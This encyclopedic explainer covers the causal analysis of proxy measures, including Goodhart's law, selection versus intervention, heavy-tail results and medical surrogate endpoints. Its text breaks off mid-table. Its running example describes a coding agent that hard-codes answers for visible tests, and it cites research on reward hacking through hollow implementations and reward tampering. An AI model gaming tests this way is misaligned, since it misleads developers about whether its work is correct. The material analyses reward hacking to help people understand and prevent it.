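# Causal analysis of proxy measures: what raises the score and what raises the intended result

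## What does it mean to ask what caused a score?

A proxy measure is a quantity that people score, reward or select on because the result they want is harder to observe. Exam marks stand in for learning, and tumour shrinkage in a drug trial stands in for longer survival. The causal analysis of proxy measures studies what raises the measure, what raises the intended result, and when one action raises both. It draws on statistics, epidemiology and philosophy, and more recently on computer science, because developers train and rank AI systems by automatic scores. Here, M is the measure, Y is the target (the result people actually want), and T is an action or treatment that someone might take. The best-known problem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimise it. Explaining that tendency requires a clear definition of what it means to cause a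 score.

### A coding agent and its tests

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits software with little supervision. Suppose a developer runs the agent's program against tests that the agent can read. The score, M, is the share of tests the program passes. The developer wants a program that works on every input users will supply, so the intended result, Y, is the share of those inputs it handles correctly. Sound work, W, such as reading the specification closely and dealing with awkward inputs, makes the program more correct, and a more correct program passes more tests. Test-specific effort, S, raises the score without making the program more correct. The crudest example is a line of code that recognises a test input and returns the expected answer.

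A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its direct effect:

W → Y → M ← S

Correctness is a mediator in this diagram, a variable through which one thing affects another. Sound work raises the score only through correctness. Now suppose that a generous time budget, B, leads the agent to do more sound work and more test-specific work. B is then a confounder of S and Y, a common cause that makes them correlate although neither affects the other. Across many runs, the programs with the most special-case code would tend to be the better programs, and someone who had only the records might conclude that special-casing the tests improves software.

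The missing arrows are also assumptions. There is no arrow from S to W, so a developer who suspects that special-casing takes time away from sound work should add one and then expect S to harm correctness. There is also no arrow from M to Y, because overwriting the test report with a perfect score would not fix any bugs.

A structural causal model puts equations behind the arrows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has variables inside the model, background variables for whatever the model leaves out, a function that fixes each inside variable from its direct causes and its background term, and a probability distribution over the background. For the coding agent, with B as given, the functions are:

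- W = f_W(B, U_W)
- S = f_S(B, U_S)
- Y = f_Y(W, U_Y)
- M = f_M(Y, S, U_M)

All the randomness comes from the U terms. U_Y might include a mistake the agent happened to make with leap years, and U_M might include which inputs the test author happened to pick. Once these background values are set, the equations determine everything else.

Everitt and colleagues apply the same tools to a system that recommends posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and also indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user's clicks more predictable. The unwanted route to the score runs through a mediator, the user's opinions, and a click count alone cannot separate the two routes.

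### Predicting, changing and looking back

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In a structural model, the intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob and the gas supply determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. If the knob is on high and someone forces the flame to low by other means, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because changes travel only forward along the arrows. For the same reason, do(M = 100%), the doctored test report, does not change Y.

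Observing a value is different from setting it by intervention, because an observed value is evidence about its causes. The same entry describes a woman, Cheryl, whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas and gives her migraines. She has a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and about 12% of the days when she does not. Eating a banana therefore predicts a migraine, but if an intervention determines whether she eats one, her chance of a migraine is 26% either way, because bananas have no effect on her migraines.

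So a question about a score can be any of three quite different questions:

- What predicts the score? This concerns P(M | S = s), the distribution of scores among runs where test-specific effort happened to be s.
- What changes the score? This concerns P(M | do(S = s)), the distribution if someone imposed that level of effort on every run.
- What would this program have scored, given everything known about it, had the agent made no test-specific effort?

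These are the levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that information from one level is generally not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Even a perfect experiment may not answer the retrospective question. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and you say heads and lose. The interventional effect of saying heads rather than tails is zero, since either call wins half the time, but the counterfactual effect, given that you said heads and lost, is $10,000.

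Suppose the agent's program has passed every visible test, and a reviewer finds special-case code for one leap-year test. Would the score have been as high without that code? We can answer such counterfactual questions with a structural model in three steps.

1. Infer the background conditions from what actually happened. The perfect score is weak evidence here, since the special-case code would have produced a pass regardless. If the reviewer tries other leap-year dates and the program gets them wrong, a slip in U_Y becomes very likely.
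2. Make the change. Replace the equation for S with S = 0 and keep the other equations.
3. Recompute M with the background conditions from step 1. With the slip present and the special case gone, the leap-year test fails and the score drops. Had the other dates come out right, the recomputed score would probably have been the same as the real one.

The average effect of special-casing across all runs would not have answered this, because it mixes programs that needed the trick with programs that did not. The order of the steps also matters, because a counterfactual starts from observations of the world where nobody intervened, whereas predicting the result of a real intervention uses observations made after the change. Step 3 needs the whole set of equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that without them, data usually give only upper and lower bounds on the probability of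 a counterfactual, which makes any single high score hard to explain.

### What makes an arrow causal

The philosopher James Woodward ties causation to intervention. On his account, X causes Z if some intervention on X would change Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions for an intervention. It alone must fix X, it must not affect Z by a route that bypasses X, it must not result from something that affects Z by such a route, and it must leave Z's other causes unchanged. A developer who wants to know whether test-specific effort causes high scores might hide the test file, which stops special-casing and lowers scores. But if an agent without the file also rereads the specification more carefully, sound work has changed too, and the fall in scores no longer isolates the effect of test-specific effort. A drug trial has the same problem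 when the act of giving a pill helps patients and the drug does not. Critics call Woodward's account circular because its definition of an intervention already uses causal terms. Woodward gives up on reducing causation to something non-causal, but he replies that the definition requires causal knowledge only about other relationships, not about whether X causes Z, which seems enough for anyone planning an experiment.

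Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, starts instead from particular events. One event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without it, and a cause is anything linked to the effect by a chain of such dependences. To judge what would have happened, Lewis considers the possible worlds most like ours in which the supposed change holds, and these typically have the same past as ours. In his example, a barometer's reading depends on the air pressure, but if the reading had been higher, the pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong, because a world with one faulty instrument is closer to ours than a world with different weather. Likewise, if this program's score had been higher, most likely the test would have been faulty and the program the same. Decades of counterexamples have since cast doubt on any simple version of the theory, according to the Stanford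 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, current text 2024). Woodward (2023), in *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability*, also doubts that Lewis's worlds can replace interventions without relying on causal information. The two accounts still agree on the direction of dependence between a measure and what it measures.

### Two effects, and what data can settle

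Let T = 1 mean that the developer lets the agent read the tests and T = 0 that the developer hides them. Each programming task then has two potential scores, M(1) and M(0), and two potential levels of correctness, Y(1) and Y(0). Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Only one of each pair ever occurs, so nobody can observe the effect of T on a single task, and most studies settle for averages:

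- the effect on the measure, E[M(1) − M(0)]
- the effect on the target, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The definitions don't require these two quantities to have the same sign. Reading the tests may clarify a vague specification and raise both M and Y, or it may prompt special-casing and raise only M. If the agent gives up sound work to write special cases, M can rise while Y falls. The points gained from special cases can also offset the points lost from the abandoned work, so that M stays flat while the software gets worse.

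The action also has to be well defined. Wang and colleagues list the requirement that a treatment have no hidden versions, and give obesity as a classic example of an ill-defined treatment. "More effort" is ill-defined in the same way for a coding agent, because it could mean more W or more S, and the effect on correctness depends on which.

Identification means showing that the available data, together with stated assumptions, determine the value of a causal quantity. Random assignment of T identifies both averages if someone records both outcomes. Without it, the usual assumption is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among cases with the same recorded characteristics L, who gets the treatment is as good as random. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training programme, where educated and motivated people are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work without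 the programme. Analysts can adjust for this by comparing enrolled and unenrolled people within each level of L, then averaging the differences over the population. This works only if L includes everything that affects both enrolment and employment, which cannot be confirmed from the data. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, states the general rule that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

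Proxy measures add a further difficulty that randomising T does not remove. Suppose the score is a simple sum, M = cY + gS + U, and T affects M only through Y and S. Then

effect of T on M = c × (effect of T on Y) + g × (effect of T on S)

A large randomised experiment that records only scores can estimate the left-hand side, the effect on M, as precisely as we like. But the right-hand side has two unknown effects, and infinitely many combinations of them fit that estimate, however many scores we collect. To narrow them down, we need an assumption that links the measure to the target, for instance that T does not change test-specific effort. The last term is then zero, and the effect on Y is the effect on M divided by c. We still have to get c from other evidence, such as earlier programs for which someone checked both the score and the real correctness.

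Recording Y as well gives the effect of T on Y directly, but it may still not reveal how measure and target are connected. This matters in medicine, where the measure can be a cause of the target, as blood pressure is of strokes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a pair of equation systems that shows the problem. In T, M and Y, the first is

M = aT + U and Y = bT + kM + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives another system:

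M = aT + U and Y = (b + ka)T + V′, where V′ = kU + V

Both systems fit exactly the same observations of all three variables. Read causally, however, the first implies that changing M by some other means would change Y by k per unit, while the second implies that Y would not change. In the second system, M and Y move together because the background factor U, a hidden confounder, affects both. Randomising T rules out confounders of T and its effects, but not confounders of M and Y, so anyone who prefers the first system needs a reason from outside the data.

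### Choosing high scorers and changing how scores arise

Selection means choosing among existing cases by their score without changing how the score comes about. A developer who ships the top scorer of a hundred finished programs is selecting. This makes no program better or worse, and the relevant quantity is P(Y | M = m), the correctness of programs that score m. Since correctness is one cause of the score, a high score is usually good evidence of correctness.

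A high score is also evidence of test-specific effort. Among programs with the same time budget and the same high score, those with more special-casing tend to be less correct. A program that got full marks with no special-casing probably did so by being correct, but full marks are much weaker evidence of correctness when a program special-cases heavily. So even selection alone can fill the shortlist with programs that are there because of S.

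An intervention on the agent or its surroundings changes the programs themselves. If M and Y are strongly correlated among programs that the agent wrote without seeing the tests, the developer can soundly use M to choose among those programs. But if the developer then shows the agent the tests, or rewards it for passing them, the equation for S changes, and P(Y | M = m) can change even though the tests and the scoring stay the same. Training by reward combines selection and intervention. It selects high-scoring behaviour from what the agent already does, then alters the agent to produce more of it, so each round of selection is also an intervention on the next round's programs.

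## Why does a measure stop tracking its target once it is optimised?

Goodhart's law comes from British monetary policy around 1970. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, had estimated how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relationship looked stable. Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) describes what followed. The Bank used the finding to argue for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, because a stable relationship meant that interest rates alone could control the money supply. The limits ended in 1971, and within two years broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, was growing far faster than the equation predicted. Banks had begun to compete for deposits by offering much higher interest rates. Some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed, which adds to broad money without anyone spending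 more. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, continued to behave as before.

Goodhart saw that these equations also failed abroad, in most developed countries, between 1972 and 1974. The failure was almost always worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its indicator. In a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, he turned this into a half-serious law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", where "target" means the number people aim for rather than Y.

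The monetary evidence was suggestive at best. Critics blamed the British surge on lax policy, and broad money kept some value as a warning because it rose and fell before inflation did. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), a later Reserve Bank review, cites a comparison across developed economies in which targeted definitions of money again related to the economy differently from untargeted ones. It adds that people may respond little to a small policy change because changing habits takes effort, though a series of small changes can add up.

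### Four mechanisms

The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which optimisation can break the relationship between a measure and its target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a simple model of each, and calls whoever uses the measure the "regulator".

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an inexact measure, M = Y + noise. A regulator who picks cases with high M picks partly for high noise, so Y predictably falls short of M. If Y and the noise are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

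E[Y | M = m] = m × Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(noise))

The fraction is below 1, so each extra point of M brings less than a point of Y, but always some gain. A regulator facing only this problem should still choose the top scorer and expect a bit less than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches scores outside the range where people learnt the relationship between the measure M and the target Y. Sometimes the learnt relationship was too simple, like a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve. In this case, M equals Y plus an error that varies by case and is small in ordinary cases. Other times the relationship itself changes at a threshold, so that Y = M + x below it and Y = M + y above it. For example, wind speed depends on height in one way within the atmosphere's lowest layer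 and in another way above it. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator acts on the system and the action changes how the measure relates to the target. This can happen even if nobody has misunderstood anything. For example, a map of wind speeds is a good guide to where to put a windmill, but building enough windmills in one place slows the wind and makes the map out of date.

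Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own, and one version can occur without any reward. Let the score be M = Y + X, where Y is the target and X is whatever else affects the score. Suppose another agent cares about a different quantity, Q, and filters the candidates before the regulator sees them, keeping those for which Q × X is large. Some of these have high Q and high X, and others have very negative Q and very negative X. When the regulator picks the high scorers, most of the second group drop out, and the remaining candidates are high in Q. If X averages zero and is independent of Q, then Q and Q × X are uncorrelated across all candidates, so the agent's filter would look harmless in the full records.

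The other version is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill. Here the regulator's reward gives the agent a reason to raise M, so the agent finds and changes a cause of M that was constant or unnoticed when the regulator studied the system.

Authors do not always apply these labels in the same way. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies them to coding agents and gives unit tests as its causal example. Tests usually accompany careful development, so they correlate with correct code, but a language model asked to add tests can write ones that pass without developing the code carefully. The paper classifies 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations, which satisfy the checker and do little else, as extremal Goodhart. The case for calling these runs causal is at least as strong,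 since an agent that writes a hollow function changes how the score is produced.

### What the regulator can intervene on

Manheim and Garrabrant split causal Goodhart into three cases, according to which variable the regulator sets.

The first is a shared cause, M ← X → Y. Suppose M and Y each equal X plus an independent error, where X has a standard deviation of 1 and each error has a standard deviation of 0.5. M and Y then correlate at 0.8. If the regulator sets X to 2 in every case, both averages rise to 2, but the correlation drops to zero because only the independent errors still vary. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains students in general test-taking, and the results of two tests become less correlated than before. The students may well be better off, but the regulator can no longer use M for further decisions.

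In the second case, the target affects the measure through an intermediary, Y → X → M. Learning (Y) affects the answers a student writes (X), and the answers determine the grade (M). A teacher who hands out the answers beforehand sets X directly, so grades rise, learning does not change, and the grades no longer carry information about learning.

In the third case the regulator sets the measure directly, as when a teacher alters the grades. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) presents a deliberately simple problem of this kind, in which a learning agent can tamper with a variable that would otherwise predict its reward.

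All three interventions weaken or destroy the correlation, but only the one on the shared cause improves the target. So a weaker or missing correlation does not prove that the intervention failed.

Garrabrant originally used "causal Goodhart" for cases where a measure merely correlates with the goal and someone raises the measure without affecting the goal. The joint paper widens the term to include interventions that also help the goal, but still excludes pure selection. If a regulator only chooses among existing cases and overlooks a shared cause, regressional or extremal effects may be worse, but the paper does not count this as causal Goodhart.

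*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the term "causal Goodhart" differently. In its example, the length and quality of an answer both depend on how informative it is, and a reward model (a model trained to score answers) has learnt to reward length. According to the paper, selecting on that reward gives longer answers that are no better. This causal structure does not quite support that conclusion. If informative answers tend to be longer, then the longest answers in a batch of varying informativeness are better than average. Selecting on length fails to improve quality only when the answers are equally informative, which could roughly describe many attempts by one model at one question. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about holding a shared cause fixed, and they liken the result to extremal Goodhart.

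### Two ways to reach a score of 5

A small example shows how much the difference between selection and intervention can matter. Let

Y = A
M = A + 2B + noise

where A, B and the noise are independent and normally distributed, average zero, and have standard deviations of 1, 0.1 and 0.3. For a coding agent, A might be sound work and B test-specific effort, which hardly varies as long as nobody rewards it. The variance of M is 1 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 1.13, and the correlation between M and Y is 1/√1.13, or about 0.94. Most people would be delighted with a measure that good.

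Suppose the regulator searches existing cases for one with M = 5. Only about one case in 800,000 scores that high, but a regulator who finds one can expect Y to be 5/1.13, or about 4.4. Of the 0.6 difference between M and Y, roughly 0.4 comes from noise and 0.2 from B.

Now suppose instead that an agent can shift A by a and B by b, at a cost of (a² + b²)/2, and maximises M minus that cost. Its gain is

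a + 2b − (a² + b²)/2

which is largest at a = 1 and b = 2. M rises by 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and Y rises by 1.

Under selection, each cause contributes to the gain in proportion to how much it makes scores vary, and B accounts for under 4% of the variance of M. The agent's choice depends instead on how many points a unit of effort adds. Effort on B adds twice as many points as effort on A, so four of the agent's five points come from B. Nobody could have learned this from the records, because a shift of 2 in B is twenty times its standard deviation and no recorded case would come near it.

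The correlation is also a poor warning sign here. If every agent makes the same shift, M and Y still correlate at 0.94 across agents, because adding a constant to everyone's score does not change a correlation. But a score of 5 now goes with an expected Y of 1 instead of 4.4. If only half the agents respond, the correlation falls to about 0.74, which greatly understates the loss.

The result depends on how much effort each shift takes. If shifting B took a hundred times as much effort, the agent would shift it by only 0.02, and M would rise by 1.04 while Y still rose by 1. A designer can therefore repair the measure by making B harder to change or by giving it less weight in the score, even though neither change would improve the original correlation much.

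### Causes, effects and siblings of the target

In the example, the measure M is an effect of the target Y. Most test scores are also effects of what they are meant to measure. Raising such a score is safe only if it is done by acting on the target or its causes.

A measure can also share a common cause with its target. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines officials who notice that sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later, because couples who plan to marry buy rings and many of them go on to have children. The officials restrict ring sales to slow population growth, but people marry without rings or have children without marrying, and ring sales stop predicting births. Steele uses the story to show that Goodhart's law concerns real regularities that hold under the institutions of the time but may not hold under others.

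A measure can stop tracking its target even when it is a cause of that target. *Constructing Goodhart* illustrates this with the old story of Soviet nail factories, which were judged on the number of nails they made and produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails is a cause of their total economic value, along with size and strength, so more nails of the same kind would have been worth more. But the factories raised the number by cutting the size, which increased one cause of value and reduced another. Medicine has a similar problem called the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a measure that is good for patients but still harms the patients.

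Whether an action that raises the score also improves the target depends on everything the action changes along the way, not only on whether the measure is a cause of the target. The target can improve even when the measure is not a cause, if the action works through a cause they share, and raising a measure that is a cause can still do damage.

### How far selection alone can go wrong

Selection can do more harm than it appeared to do in the example. If the discrepancy D = M − Y always lies between −e and e, the case with the highest M has a Y at most 2e below the best available, however large the search. Selection can therefore do serious harm only if D can become large, and the harm also depends on how often it does.

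El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, made this precise. They kept only the top fraction of cases by M and studied how the correlation between M and Y, and the average of Y, change as that fraction shrinks towards zero. In most of their results D is independent of Y, and the outcome depends on how quickly large values of D become rare (the tail of D).

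When Y and D are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and Y among top scorers approaches zero as the cutoff for M rises, but extremely slowly. In the example above, the correlation is only about 0.47 among cases with M over 5, yet their average Y is about 4.6. The measure is therefore still very good at finding the best cases, although it has become bad at ranking them.

If Y is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and D has an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, then raising the cut-off improves Y only up to a point. Past that point, all cases above the cut-off exceed it by the same amount on average, whatever their Y, so the regulator learns nothing more by raising it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect because further selection is useless but not harmful.

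A power law gives D a much heavier tail, and the correlation can then turn negative, which they call a strong effect. When errors follow a power law, those that exceed a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. A case with low Y needs a larger error to reach the cut-off than a case with high Y, so it tends to overshoot by more when it gets there. Among cases above the cut-off, the very highest scores therefore belong disproportionately to those with low Y. As selection gets stricter, the average of Y first rises, then drops sharply, and ends up back where it would be with no selection.

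For heavy tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rule of thumb that the fraction of cases kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The risk depends on the tail, though. With normal errors, a correlation of 0.94 was enough to pick out one case in 800,000. If Y has a heavier tail than D, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1, because a very high score is then most likely to come from a very high Y.

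Independence between Y and D is a strong assumption. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* discusses a similar model, with the objection that independence is implausible because people usually worry about proxies that behave differently in different settings. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption and sorted the outcomes mainly by what happens to the target:

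| Outcome as the cut-off on M rises | Correlation among top scorers | Average of Y |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | approaches its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum |

The two papers define "strong" and "weak" slightly differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang class the power-law case above as strong because the correlation turned negative, but under the later paper's definitions it is weak because Y returns to its average, not its minimum.

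When Y and D are jointly normal and Y has the larger variance, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the outcome is benign whatever the dependence between them. For a high cut-off m, the average of Y is approximately

m × (Var(Y) + c) / (Var(Y) + Var(D) + 2c)

where c is the covariance of Y and D. With c = 0 this gives the same 1/1.13 as in the example. Their other case is much worse. Y has an exponential distribution, D has a heavy tail, and large discrepancies tend to come with low values of Y, so selecting on M drives Y down to zero, its minimum. Oddly, Y falls faster when the tail of D is lighter. In their construction, a large error is then stronger evidence that Y is low.

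Dependence between D and Y can cause even more harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which D averages zero and has the same variance at every level of Y, yet stricter selection on M drives the average of Y towards minus infinity. This happens because D has its heaviest tails where Y is worst.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system that suggests a number, asks the user whether it should be higher or lower, and adjusts by a step whose size the designers choose. The user's taste drifts towards what they have already consumed, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 step sizes, the measure and the target had a correlation of 0.8. The best step size had a true score of 56,539, but the one that scored highest on the measure had a true score of 986. The scoring formula may explain much of that gap, since a near-perfect recommendation earns up to 100,000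 points in one round and a miss by 0.1 earns about 100, so a few lucky hits can make up most of the total. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

Other papers examine how much optimisation is too much. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies the critical point beyond which further optimisation of an imperfect proxy lowers the true objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless specifying that reward takes an astronomical number of bits. Its more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law, is that under certain conditions, for any given amount of information about the true reward, some proxy improves on the present state if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A designer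 would still have to find that proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the weak and strong cases to argue for a limit on how hard general-purpose AI systems optimise.

The tail results cover only selection, because El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka represent optimisation as keeping the cases with M above a cut-off. By that standard the example with A and B is benign, since all its variables are normally distributed, but an agent that could change B still got five points of M for one point of Y. A thin-tailed discrepancy between M and Y in past data therefore gives no protection against someone who can change its causes.

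Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) brought causal structure into this line of work in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. They concluded that a model that learns from data without accounting for the causal structure behind them ends up with a proxy that diverges from the goal. Their formalism distinguishes a classic confounder, a new structure they call mirror confounding, and a cascade adapted from earlier work. Each includes the goal, the proxy and the inputs the model learns from, and some also include hidden variables.

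### Can one check the causal structure first?

To avoid causal Goodhart, Garrabrant advised using statistical methods to infer the causal structure and checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on the proxy. Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, objected that people cannot infer causal structure well even from randomised trials, unless they test every combination of factors. Ten on-off factors have 1,024 combinations. Manheim also called the problem NP-hard, which roughly means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. When a commenter asked in what sense that was true, Manheim pointed to a paper but admitted not being an expert in computational complexity.

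The objection is strongest against an optimiser that can change many variables at once in a system nobody fully understands. It is weaker against someone with one planned action, who can randomise it and record both M and Y without drawing the whole causal diagram. *Goodhart typology via structure function and randomness* assumes for simplicity that learning comes only from observation, and Manheim's pessimism is easier to accept under that assumption.

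Trials also have limits when the action changes the system. One windmill barely affects the wind, so a trial with one reveals little about the effect of a thousand. Manheim gives the example of removing birds that eat crops when the same birds also eat other pests. Manheim expects AI systems to make such mistakes mostly once they are fully deployed, because test environments are usually simple and well specified. Telling a system to keep its impact small may not help, because it would estimate that impact with the same faulty causal model.

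Garrabrant's check is also the wrong test in some cases. The nail factories would have passed it, since the number of nails does cause value, while a programmer who raises test scores by writing better software would have failed it, since test scores do not cause good software. It is better to ask how a particular plan would raise the measure. One commenter on Manheim's post suggested having an AI system explain this. If the goal is happiness, measured by an online questionnaire, and the plan is to hack the questionnaire's server, a person can reject the plan without understanding how the hack works. Manheim replied that this still requires people to understand the domain, and that too often they don't.

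## If an action improves the measure, does it improve the target?

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The investigators of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial wanted to know whether suppression actually prevented sudden death. They first tried the drugs on each patient and went on only with those whose extra beats a drug could suppress. They then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had to be stopped early because too many of the patients taking them were dying. After an average of ten months, the deaths in those parts of the trial were:

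| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Here M is suppression of the extra beats and Y is survival. The drugs improved M but raised the death rate from 3.5% to 8.3%. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in the two groups, so they gave no warning of the extra deaths, which the investigators could not explain.

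The drugs suppressed the beats, and the beats predicted death, but that was not enough to make the beats a valid surrogate. Statisticians have proposed several definitions of what else a surrogate needs.

### Three definitions of a valid surrogate

Prentice (1989) gave the earliest formal definition. A good surrogate should, in a phrase that Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, quote, "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". In particular, a valid test of whether T affects M should also be a valid test of whether T affects Y. To make this checkable, Prentice required that M predict Y and that, among patients with the same M, the treatment make no further difference:

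P(Y | M, T) = P(Y | M)

Suppose this holds in a randomised trial where M and Y are each either 0 (bad) or 1 (good). Then

effect of T on Y = (effect of T on M) × [P(Y = 1 | M = 1) − P(Y = 1 | M = 0)]

If the criterion holds, a treatment that does not change M does not change the average of Y, and if M and Y are positively associated, a treatment that raises M also raises Y. But this is guaranteed only in the trial where someone has checked the criterion, and checking it requires data on Y under both treatments. The surrogate was supposed to make collecting those data unnecessary.

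*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) adds that few measures could capture the whole effect of a treatment. Data can refute the criterion but never prove it, because it is a claim of no difference. A later statistic, the proportion explained, instead estimates how much of the effect on Y disappears after adjusting for M. It is hard to interpret, partly because it exceeds 1 when the adjustment reverses the sign of the effect.

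The Prentice criterion also concerns averages, which can hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 when the measure M is 0 and 0.75 when M is 1, under either treatment, so the criterion holds exactly. The treatment never lowers anyone's M, raising M harms nobody, and the average of the target Y rises by 0.03. Yet the treatment makes Y worse for 23.5% of people, because it also affects Y in ways that don't involve M.

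The statistician Steffen Lauritzen excludes such routes by defining M as a strong surrogate if T affects Y only through M, as in T → M → Y. So if the treatment does not change a person's M, it does not change that person's Y. A hidden factor U may still affect both M and Y. Support for the claim that M meets this definition has to come mostly from knowledge of how the treatment works.

Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed the principal surrogate in 2002. They group patients by both potential scores, M(0) and M(1). M is a principal surrogate if, in every group where M(0) equals M(1), the treatment also leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. This guarantees that the treatment can affect Y only if it affects M, which they call causal necessity. Every strong surrogate is also a principal surrogate. Only one of the two scores ever occurs for each patient, so assigning patients to groups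 requires further assumptions. The definition also places no condition on patients whose M does change, although a surrogate is meant to be informative for these patients.

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim gave two counterexamples to the principal surrogate in a technical report, *Transportability across studies*. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes one as a measure that robustly predicts the effect on Y but fails the definition, and the other as a measure that satisfies the definition but is useless as a predictor. A simple example of the first kind is a test that detects nine out of ten cures, whoever the patient is. The drug's effect on test results is always nine tenths of its effect on cures, so the test is an excellent predictor. But some patients are cured without any change in their test result, so the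 test is not a principal surrogate. A simple example of the second kind is urine colour, when the pill contains a dye that turns everyone's urine orange. No patient has the same urine colour with and without the pill, so there is no group in which the definition could fail. Urine colour is therefore a principal surrogate, even though it doesn't help predict whether the drug works.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *External Validity and Transportability*, argue that a surrogate should predict effects reliably when conditions change, and that the Prentice and principal-surrogate definitions are inadequate because they do not require this. They define M as a surrogate if measuring it in a new population lets researchers carry over the effect of T on Y without measuring Y again, whatever makes the populations differ. Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification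 -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl*, accept part of this criticism, agreeing that their own measure, which builds on principal surrogates, evaluates a surrogate only within one vaccine trial. They still find it useful for choosing which immune responses to measure in early vaccine trials, and that may be enough for a researcher who has to choose something to measure.

### Two positive effects that combine into a negative one

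Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that none of the three definitions rules out what they named the surrogate paradox, in which, on average, T raises M and M raises Y, but T lowers Y. When M has two values and meets the Prentice criterion exactly, the paradox can occur only if M and Y are negatively associated even though M's causal effect on Y is positive. Confounding can produce this negative association.

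Yin and colleagues reproduce Chen and colleagues' illustration for a strong surrogate, with invented numbers for an antiarrhythmic drug. M = 1 means a normal heart rhythm and Y = 1 means survival. A hidden factor divides patients into two groups, which we can call vulnerable and resilient:

| | Vulnerable (30%) | Resilient (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Normal rhythm with the drug | 79% | 99% |
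| Survival with abnormal rhythm | 0% | 98% |
| Survival with normal rhythm | 98% | 99% |

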